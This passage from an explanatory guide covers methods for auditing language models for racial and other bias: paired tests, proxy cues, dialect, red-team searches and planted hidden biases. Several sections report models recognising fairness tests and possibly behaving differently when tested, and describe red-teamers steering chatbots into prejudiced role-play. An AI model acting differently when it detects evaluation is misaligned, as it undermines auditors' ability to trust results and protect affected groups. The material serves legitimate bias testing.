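The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If all 1,000 pairs came from ten applications, each tried with 100 pairs of names, a single odd application could produce most of the imbalance. The tester should then calculate one gap per application and analyse those ten gaps. Young and Matthews began with six cases, too few for this analysis. Six gaps would all point the same way by chance 2 times in 64, or 3%, so even a perfectly consistent result could not have been statistically significant after correction for the seven comparisons they made with each model. They later added 50 cases written by a clinician.

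#### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who makes 36 comparisons at the 5% significance threshold can expect about two significant results even if the model treats every group alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that threshold by the number of comparisons. The result in the table would remain significant after a correction for 14 comparisons, where the threshold is 0.36%, but not for 36, where it is 0.14%. Other methods are less strict, and the tester should choose a method before seeing any results.

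#### Planting a disparity

A tester who finds no disparity needs to show that the analysis could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to some of their ranking data. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero, so it could have missed the published effect they were looking for in rankings, which was 0.067 of a position.

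### What the cues carry besides race

A name can suggest class, age and region as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their study, but the choice of names still matters. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked people what race they associated with various names. Highly educated Black mothers more commonly give names like Jalen and Nia, and people were less likely to perceive these names as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. A tester who uses only names like DaShawn sends a clearer signal of race but may partly be measuring a reaction to class.

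Using several names per group helps reveal effects specific to one name. In Young and Matthews's first study, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Nearly all the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. Other patients averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 more than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name in the study, the researchers might have reported a bias against white men.

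A model can also associate a surname with social status without using that association in its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some common and some typical of the elite. When asked to guess what kind of school or university a person had attended, seven models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status. All eight then scored applicants with identical records for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The surname had practically no effect in five models, and the results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, with no consistent advantage for the elite. Because proxy capacity and proxy use can differ in this way, a model's stereotypes are poor evidence about its decisions.

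Other cues can also affect decisions for reasons besides the group they suggest. A neighbourhood may legitimately matter if a job requires someone to arrive quickly in an emergency. A hobby such as sailing suggests money as much as race, and a different writing style can make an application harder to follow. As a precaution, testers can include control pairs that differ in an equally visible detail with no link to the group, and check whether that detail changes decisions as much as the cue does.

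The choice of cue can reverse a test's conclusion about which race a model favours. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries and legal rights. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations by real users, or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got the more favourable answers. A tester who relied on a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time.

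One reason is that models often fail to connect a cue with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of Black users when they stated their race, but only 9% to 36% from a name, depending on the list of names, and 10% from dialect. But a model can react to a cue without connecting it with race. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed that users who wrote in dialect were Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected those of the other two models.

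The likely explanation is that dialect changes the text in other ways. Translating the prompts into dialect lowered their measured reading level, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Such a disparity still harms people who write in dialect. It could support a claim of disparate impact, but it is weaker evidence that the model treats them worse because of their race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each cue, not an average.

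### Hiring decisions across model generations

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could. They told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. They used 6,006 real entry-level job postings with four pairs of candidates each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white.

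The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white-sounding names. This is almost the same as what Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, and seven of those results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

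OpenAI's models favoured white-sounding names in 2023, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed a gap indistinguishable from zero in 2026. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias first overshot and then improved. They did not test this explanation, and with only one model from 2023 they cannot show that other models of that time behaved the same way. The study does explain some of the conflict between audits, since many of the early ones tested GPT-3.5. It also shows why a tester should look for gaps in both directions, because a screening tool that favours Black applicants also fails the test of equal treatment.

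### Question format and recognition of the test

Model generation can't fully explain why audit results differ, because audits have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the reverse, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, the same two models favoured women when choosing among job candidates but suggested lower salaries for them when assessing candidates one at a time.

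Lukk suspected that the format of the question was responsible, and varied only that. Fourteen models assessed 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had a small advantage. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.07 of a position below white claimants, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants. The differences are tiny, but an auditor who used only one format could have reported bias in either direction, depending on the format.

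A larger difference appeared when the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. If the requests were identical except for the names, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the average racial gap was $36. If the claimants also had different stories, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of cases, and the gap rose to $121. The models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias. Lukk also considers a more charitable explanation, that an equal split is correct when only the names differ.

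#### The September 2026 audit

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the effect of format extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they combined each of 12 profiles with the same 40 names. The models rated applications singly, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applications in one request, with ties allowed. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with white applicants, and women with men, in every field and format.

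None of the 36 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Ratings were slightly higher for Black applicants. In lending, for example, the advantage was 0.045 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which would have been significant if it had been the study's only test. The audit therefore does not rule out a small preference of the kind that Lukk and Gao and colleagues found.

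The order of the applications mattered about as much as any group difference. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by an average of 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest group effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, although this difference could be due to chance. A tester who always listed the white applicant first could have produced a racial gap where none existed.

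Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the models recognised the tests by showing each model a request it had received and asking what the request was for. One version of the question offered a list of purposes that included a fairness test, and the other was open-ended.

| Four applications in one request | Rankings tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called one in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
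| Identical, with names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, with names of four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, with names of one race | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always identified openly paired tests. But they tied the applications with different hobbies just as often as those with names of different races, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. Identical applications deserve equal ranks, so a request that contains four of them does not measure bias. A leading question also inflates recognition. With the list, models labelled 74% of the requests in the table's last row as fairness tests, although those requests did not compare races. Even the answers in the models' own words only show what a model concludes when asked, not whether it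 was suspicious when it made the decision.

A tester can avoid the problem by sending the two versions of an application in separate requests. The models' free-text responses never described a single application as a fairness test. If the real system ranks candidates side by side, the tester can include applications of different quality in each request and rotate the names across many requests. Each name then appears equally often with each application, and no request contains a matched pair.

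Vohra and Ravikiran also repeated Lukk's original test on their five models. Both results pointed in the same directions as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal Lukk found may therefore depend on the charity requests, or on details such as whether the instructions explicitly permit ties.

### Dialect compared with names

Names now produce small gaps that often favour minorities, but dialect still produces large gaps against them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers' personalities from recordings in different dialects. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writer was like. The models associated African American English with words such as "dirty" and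 "lazy", although they described African Americans positively when a question mentioned them openly. Training with human feedback, a common way to make models behave better, seemed to widen the gap between these positive descriptions and the negative associations with the dialect.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with both names and dialect. All 19 called people with Black-sounding names hireable more often than people with white-sounding names, by an average of 3 points. When the models judged short introductions in dialect and in standard English, all 19 called the dialect writer hireable less often, by an average of 31 points. They were also 77 points less likely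 to call the tone professional and 69 points less likely to call the writer educated. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors most often look for, but not the less visible one.

This is strong evidence that a model can pass a test that uses names but fail one that uses dialect. The size of the gap is less certain, because the study used only 15 pairs of introductions, and Törnberg wrote many features of the dialect into them. Readers may also regard any informal writing as less professional. A third version in informal standard English would help testers separate reactions to dialect from reactions to informality.

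The format of the question also affects dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English translations on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the ratings of the two versions was larger when a model rated them together than when it rated them separately, and it grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Lukk found the opposite with names, where a visible comparison led to equal treatment, so testers can't assume that an obvious test will always make a model treat groups more equally.

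The bias may begin with models treating standard English as the norm. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. Most also chose the standard version in a multiple-choice test, but Gemma 3 chose the dialect version 63% of the time.

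### Pain treatment and the effect of settings

Doctors in the US give less pain treatment to patients from racial minorities than to white patients, and a model that learned from their records and writing could do the same. Young and Matthews tested 17 models for this disparity, running some in several configurations, such as with extended reasoning on or off, for a total of 24 configurations. The models assessed 56 written cases, including the 50 from a clinician, and returned 58,080 answers. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others used a name instead.

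None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Young and Matthews also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every difference larger than a chosen margin. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on the ten-point pain scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. This is much better evidence than a non-significant result alone. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction within a single model. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated race openly.

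The results for opioids are less conclusive. With six cases, the first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. With the clinician's 50 cases, most differences in who was offered an opioid were within 10 points, but a gap of that size could still matter to patients. Several models also offered opioids in nearly every case, which left little room for a difference.

The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. One model recommended the higher dose for white men in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%. Results also varied between two copies of the same model, Gemma 3. The copy that ran at higher numerical precision through a commercial provider recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. The two copies also ran on different software, so the cause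 is unclear. A tester should therefore test the exact configuration that the organisation uses, and repeat the test after an update. The commercial services charged Young and Matthews less than $15 for all their answers, so repeating the test need not be expensive.

### How much reliance on a proxy the evidence warrants

A different decision is easy to interpret when the tester changes only a name, which should not matter, but harder when the tester changes a neighbourhood or an occupation, which may contain real information about the outcome. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, addressed this by comparing how much models rely on a proxy with how much the evidence justifies relying on it.

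The researchers generated pairs of artificial patients and asked four models which patient should have priority. In the main experiment, each patient had twelve numerical fields. Eight always predicted the patient's risk. The other four were proxies whose values shifted with membership of a hidden group, and the researchers controlled how strongly these four predicted risk. The test had three steps.

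1. Give the model 80 example patients with their risk scores, and fit a simple statistical model to the same examples.
2. Replace one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Measure how much the replacement changes the chance that each model chooses that patient, with each pair shown in both orders.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the replacement had no average effect on the statistical model's choices, but it changed the language models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points. When the proxies became informative, the effect on the statistical model rose to 23 points, while the effect on the language models hardly changed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the effect was 24 points when the evidence justified none and 21 points when it justified 23. An ordinary paired test would have found about the same effect in both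 cases, even though relying on the proxies was a mistake only when they predicted nothing.

Some of the excess came from how the values were labelled. Wu and Xiao sorted the proxy values into four categories and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. All four models relied more on the numbered levels, by 5 to 17 points, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The models seem to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need. Income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores also have ordered values, and they often correlate with race. A tester can relabel such a field with arbitrary codes and check whether the model relies on it less.

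The evidence from real data is thinner. Wu and Xiao took records of discharged hospital patients and replaced each patient's type of insurance and source of admission, two variables whose values have no order. This changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices by only 0.2 points. In a separate check, they made Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, predictive of risk. Switching a patient from private insurance to Medicaid then changed the model's choices by 40 points, though the evidence warranted a change of 10.

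The comparison depends on the statistical model chosen as the standard. That model had the advantage of assuming the right kind of rule, so it shows what a well-suited method could learn from 80 examples, not what every reasonable judge would. It is also a standard for prediction, not legality, so a lender that relies on a proxy exactly as much as the evidence warrants may still be discriminating, particularly if the proxy is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic.

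### What a null result rules out

A null result supports a limited statement, such as "with these names and this question, this version of the model shows no gap larger than 3 points". The upper limit should come from the confidence interval or an equivalence test. In the September audit, Vohra and Ravikiran could exclude a penalty of more than 0.052 of a position for Black applicants in hiring rankings, a limit below the effect Lukk had reported. Their results for lending and triage were inconclusive because the detection floors, 0.13 and 0.23 of a position, were too high to exclude a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

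Averages can hide opposite effects in paired tests too, for example if a model favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for management jobs. The tester should compare the gap between groups across job types and qualification levels, and count those comparisons when correcting for multiple tests.

A paired test measures only the effect of the cue that changes. The plaintiffs in the SafeRent case alleged that its tenant-screening score disadvantaged Black applicants through their credit histories. If a score works this way, changing the name on an application doesn't change the credit history, so both versions get the same score and the test finds nothing. The bank that approves everyone from North and refuses everyone from South would also pass a test that changed only names. To detect this kind of discrimination, the tester has to change the credit history or the postcode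 itself, or compare the outcomes of real applicants. Paired tests also miss any cue that nobody thought to change, which is one reason to add an open-ended search.

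## Red-team searches for hidden discrimination

A red-team test searches for problems that nobody has suspected yet, whereas a paired test checks for one the tester already suspects, such as a hiring model giving lower scores to applicants with Black-sounding names. The term comes from security work, where a red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weak points before an enemy does. A team looking for hidden discrimination uses proxy attacks, which signal an applicant's group only through proxies, and keeps any that change the system's decision.

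Because a red team looks where it expects problems, a successful search shows that a problem exists but not how common it is. An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret unless the team has shown that it can find a problem when there is one.

### From a list of proxies to a confirmed hit

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read loan applications, bank statements and customers' messages, and to recommend approval or refusal. A red team could work as follows.

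1. List the proxies that the system actually receives. Here these include names, email addresses, postcodes, employers, card payments and the wording of messages.
2. Combine them. Thirty cues make 435 pairs, so the team should start with combinations that real applicants have. Regular payments to a halal butcher and a donation just before Eid, for example, together suggest a Muslim customer.
3. Vary the task and the length of the conversation. The team can ask for a decision, a credit limit or a summary for a loan officer, and can place the cue in the first message or after several exchanges.
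4. Keep whatever changes the decision more often than it changes when the team sends the same input twice.
5. Confirm each hit with a paired test on fresh applications that played no part in the search.

The team should retest its hits on new applications, because 200 combinations tested at the 5% level would produce about ten hits by chance alone. Suppose the team gets 25 hits and 12 of them appear again in the retest. The gaps for those 12 will probably be smaller the second time, because the team selected combinations with large gaps and some were large partly by luck. The team should report the gaps from the retest.

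A confirmed hit still needs interpretation, because the cue may carry legitimate information about repayment, or the team may have changed something else along with the cue. Control pairs help with this interpretation, as in any paired test.

### Automated searches

A language model can suggest cues faster than people can. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole search and applied it to decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. For each kind of decision, they grouped similar applications into ten clusters, took three from each cluster, and asked a language model which features might sway the decision. That model saw only these 30 applications, not the tested model's answers. For each suggested feature, the system wrote two versions of many applications, one that strengthened the feature and one that weakened or removed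 it. Another model checked whether the versions also differed in other ways, and this check eliminated 42% of the suggestions. The researchers tested each remaining feature on up to 2,500 applications and corrected for the number of features tried.

Across seven models, the search found gaps of the kind name tests find, all in favour of women and minorities. It also found gaps that a name test would have missed. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. Three models favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Either preference could disadvantage immigrants. In hiring, the model QwQ-32B offered interviews 4.0 points more often to candidates who knew Spanish, although the job description mentioned no language. A follow-up control suggested that the model was responding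 partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to knowledge of another language.

Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for hidden influences on models' decisions, so they discarded features that appeared in a model's stated reasons. A tester looking for discrimination should keep those features, because a lender that refuses people for poor English may be discriminating even if it states that reason.

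The search can only find what the suggesting model proposes, and the results vary between runs. In five runs on the same loan task with Gemma 3 12B, the system found a gender gap every time and a gap for English proficiency four times. No two runs contradicted each other, so a tester can repeat the search and pool the results. People can also add their own suggestions.

### The atlas of everyday decisions

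In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, published in November 2026, Alexander, Li and colleagues looked for bias in the small choices that AI agents might make for people, such as how to book an appointment. Most searches for bias concentrate on jobs, loans and other decisions with obvious stakes. They took 268 activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, for a total of 804 pairings.

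For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It then invented 20 characters from each group and chose on behalf of each one. The researchers kept the case if the groups' choices differed significantly. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 could write a new situation, with up to three attempts per pairing.

Two researchers tried to guess which attribute each situation was meant to test, because wording that hinted at the attribute would have undermined the comparison. They reviewed 40 suspicious situations together and excluded 26. One excluded situation offered a choice between exploring international foods and browsing local products, which could link race with foreignness. The final atlas contains 506 cases.

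In one case, a character has a spreading rash and can either book a clinic through an app or phone a smaller one nearby. GPT-5.4 used the app for 18 of the 20 Asian characters but for none of the 40 Native American and Pacific Islander characters. In another, 5 of 20 very conservative characters completed the census online, while all 80 characters with other political views did. Some patterns recurred across unrelated situations. In 20 cases with a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that chooses informal channels more often could leave its user with fewer written records to support a refund request or complaint.

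#### What the 506 cases can support

The atlas reports gaps in 506 of 804 pairings, but this 63% is not an estimate of how often everyday decisions are biased. The search was adaptive, so GPT-5.4 received feedback when an attempt failed and tried again with a different situation. Alexander and colleagues did not correct the significance tests for these repeated attempts. Three attempts at each pairing, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, could produce about 115 cases even if the model treated every group alike. The actual total is far higher, so many of the gaps are probably real.

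In the study, GPT-5.4 was given each character's group and played that person, so the cases show how the model portrays different groups. It did not judge applicants or infer a user's race from a surname. A deployed agent might apply the same assumptions to a user whose group it has inferred, but that needs a separate test with proxies.

The characters may have introduced some of the gaps. The instructions for inventing a character included the question the situation posed, such as whether this person prefers a shared reminder system or a private routine, so the description could settle the choice before the agent made it. When the researchers gave 306 of the cases to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' preferences followed a similar order in 93% and 94% of them, respectively. But both models received the characters GPT-5.4 had written, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than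 it seems.

#### Asking the public which cases matter

When a search produces hundreds of cases, someone has to decide which to investigate first. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 US adults pairs drawn from the same 306 cases and asked which of the two deserved review more. Participants who judged the same pair made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Combining all 8,010 choices still produced a ranking with 36 cases clearly high and 34 clearly low, while random choices would have separated only about 17 from the rest.

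Participants prioritised high-stakes cases and cases in which every member of a group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. Some accepted a disparity because it matched their own stereotypes. One remarked that "Men are normally more handsoff" with children. Of the 451 written explanations the researchers analysed, 13 defended a disparity this way, and nine rejected one because it contradicted a stereotype.

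Those numbers are small, but the error is serious because a reviewer who finds a stereotype believable will dismiss the cases that a discrimination test most needs to catch. Teams can reasonably use such votes to choose which cases to investigate first, but the votes are a poor reason to drop a case altogether, especially if few members of the affected group took part.

### How the choice of attacker changes the result

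The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but such rules give little guidance on how to do it. In 2024 Zollo and colleagues showed how much the choice of method can matter. They had seven language models each write 1,000 question templates meant to provoke hateful answers about a group, inserted "women" as the group, and put the questions to four chatbots. Meta's Llama 3 8B was the worst of the four at resisting the provocation across all seven sets of questions, but appeared to be the best when tested only with the questions written by Mistral 7B.

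These questions named the group openly, and the researchers measured toxic language, so the experiment did not test for discrimination through proxies. But it shows that a developer who uses only one attacker could approve the worst model by bad luck, or choose the attacker that produces the result they want.

Results can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Zollo and colleagues placed red-team attacks about gay people after zero, one, three or five exchanges about maths problems or health. When the attack opened the conversation, Google's Gemma 2 9B appeared less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but after a few ordinary exchanges the order reversed. The size of the effect varied with the attacker and the topic, so a team should test conversations like those that real users have.

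The search should also cover settings that users can change. In the same paper, the researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of women from four ethnic groups. At a low value of one setting, the groups' scores for sexualised content were similar. At higher values, the score for Latina women rose steeply while the others barely changed, so a team that tested only the low value would have missed this difference.

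#### Newer evidence from image-reading models

*DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Another model wrote questions that the picture could not settle, such as whether the person shown has difficulty learning new technology, so the only correct answer was that the target model could not tell. The question-writing model learned from the target model's mistakes, and a second agent rewrote the questions over three rounds to make them more revealing. The questions never mentioned the person's group, which was visible only in the picture.

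The researchers also took questions tailored to one model and gave them to several others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions about age.

| Model tested | Questions tailored to InternVL3-8B | Questions tailored to Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.1 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.8 | 49.8 |

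InternVL3.5-8B came last on the first set of questions and narrowly first on the second. Like the 2024 experiment, this result suggests that the ranking depends on the method used to produce the questions, although it is not an exact repeat of that experiment.

Tailoring questions to several models at once seems to help. When Li and colleagues did this with five models, the age and race rankings matched those from the original fixed questions, except that the bottom two models swapped places. On gender, the top model also fell to third.

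However, their measure counts any definite answer as biased, even a flattering one, and doesn't compare the answers for different groups. A low score may therefore partly reflect a model's willingness to guess. A tester should check whether the model's answer changes when only the age of the person in the picture changes.

### Members of affected groups as testers

People who have experienced discrimination may know cues and situations that a model or an outside expert would miss. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied red-teaming by such people in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to get ChatGPT or another chatbot to produce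 prejudiced statements about people like themselves.

The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Many drew on their own experiences. One who had worked as a private tutor had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the chatbot to play a parent gossiping about a tutor after an interview.

These successes are limited evidence of discrimination. In 37 attempts, the participant told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and a model that writes insulting dialogue on request may still judge applicants fairly. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that insiders find more. Participants probably contribute most to a discrimination test by supplying situations and cues, which the team can then build into applications and test on real decisions.

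#### What participation costs them

Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the session, and the increase was large by the usual statistical standards (an effect size of 1.08). They also reported more negative emotions, a stronger sense that others look down on their group, and lower esteem for the group. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One, whose attacks all failed, described shame at having to steer the chatbot towards calling him inferior.

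Many participants also took pride in exposing the problem and felt they were protecting others, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. Kim and colleagues measured distress only on the day, so the study doesn't show how long it lasted. They had also screened out seven volunteers with symptoms of trauma, and a team that skips this step might do more harm.

Their other safeguards would be easy to copy. They warned people about the content before recruiting them, let them stop at any time with full pay, watched for signs of distress, and offered a guided break. Afterwards they debriefed participants and gave them access to free counselling for a week. A team could probably reduce distress further by asking participants for cues and situations and letting software run the attacks, so they don't have to read dozens of insults about themselves.

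### Planting a rule to test the testers

To check a red team, someone outside it can add a known proxy rule to a copy of the system and see whether the team finds it, just as a planted disparity can check the analysis of a paired test. In the lending example, the planted rule could be to refuse applicants who live in certain postcodes and pay by prepaid card.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their automated search in a similar way. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour each of 20 features without mentioning it, which gave 40 secret biases. The search detected 34 of them and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because its filter for openly stated reasons wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the planted bias.

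A planted rule should be about as strong as the bias the team hopes to detect. In unmodified models, the automated search reported gaps of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. A rule that refuses everyone with the cue would be much easier to find. The planter can imitate a five-point gap by refusing a random one in 20 of the matching applications that the model would otherwise approve. Some rules should depend on a combination of cues, and some should take effect only after several messages.

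#### How much a clean result should reassure

A detection rate is not enough by itself, because a team that raises the alarm about every system would find every planted rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, combines it with the false-alarm rate. Let q₁ be the chance that the team reports a problem in a system that has one, and q₀ the chance that it reports one in a system that doesn't. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the system has such a problem should be multiplied by

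(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose the team finds the planted rule in 8 of the 10 copies that contain it and raises a false alarm about 1 of 10 clean copies. If the team then finds nothing in the system being tested, the odds that it has a hidden rule should be multiplied by 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22. Someone who started with a probability of 50% should lower it to 18%. If the team had raised false alarms about 7 of the 10 clean copies, the probability would fall only to 40%.

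These rates are rough, since finding 8 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate because nobody can be sure that a "clean" copy is free of bias, though confirming hits on fresh applications lowers that rate. Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The planted copy might then be easier to catch than the real system, which would make the clean result less reassuring than the formula suggests.

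Testers can easily overstate the number of trials by counting each message separately. If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each new one on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

Random sampling lets a team draw a more precise conclusion. If it tests 520 cue combinations drawn at random from its list and detects no effect, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the combinations on the list have a detectable effect. But many combinations may be variations on the same idea, and correlated results make the sample less informative. With ten variations of each idea and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 combinations provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1.1%. Neither limit covers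 cues that are not on the list.

### What to put in the report

Readers need enough detail to judge both the findings and the search. The table continues the lending example.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Search effort | Who searched, for how long, with what access, and how many independent attempts they made | Two teams with no shared notes, 40 hours each, able to submit applications but not to inspect the model; 200 combinations tried |
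| Hit rate | Apparent hits divided by combinations tried | 25 of 200 |
| Confirmation rate | Hits that held up on fresh applications | 12 of 25 |
| Severity | The size of each confirmed gap, what applicants lose, and how many real applicants have the cues | Refusals 4 points higher for a combination found in 1,500 applications a year, or about 60 extra refusals |
| Coverage | The groups, proxies, tasks and conversation lengths tested and left out; the share of planted rules found | No tests for disability or for conversations longer than five messages; 8 of 10 planted rules found |

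The report should define what it counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's published safety results for Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 test prompts led to a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out what share of all responses was harmful. A discrimination report is ambiguous in the same way if it doesn't say whether a "hit" is one changed decision, one pair of applications or one combination of cues.

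Hit rates from different searches are rarely comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer are based on comparisons of unlike things. A lender whose red team reports 25 hits may have a fairer model than a competitor whose team reports three, if the first team used more difficult cues or knew the lender's applicants better. To compare two models, a tester should collect attacks from several attackers, run all of them on both models under the same settings, and publish each attacker's results separately.

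## Checking the reasons a system gives

Two applicants can be refused the same loan for different stated reasons. A test that compares only decisions misses this difference, which matters because the reasons show each applicant what to correct or dispute before applying again. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared both decisions and reasons. The researchers took 8,373 home-loan applications from 2023 that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each application, replacing the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area, and kept all details of the applicant and the loan the same.

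Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters approved or denied each version. For each denial, they chose reasons from the nine standard codes that mortgage lenders report. Each model was tested under four sets of instructions, for 267,936 runs in total.

### Equal decisions with unequal reasons

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in denials. It denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood's figures. Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama adapted for finance also denied the minority versions more often in most comparisons.

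Mistral-7B showed almost no gap, denying 20.9% of both versions of those New York applications. But when it denied both versions of an application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the white one. It chose the code "Other" for 51% of the minority versions and 8% of the white ones. These figures come from at most 78 applications, but Mistral chose "Other" significantly more often for minority versions in 11 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other", and US credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

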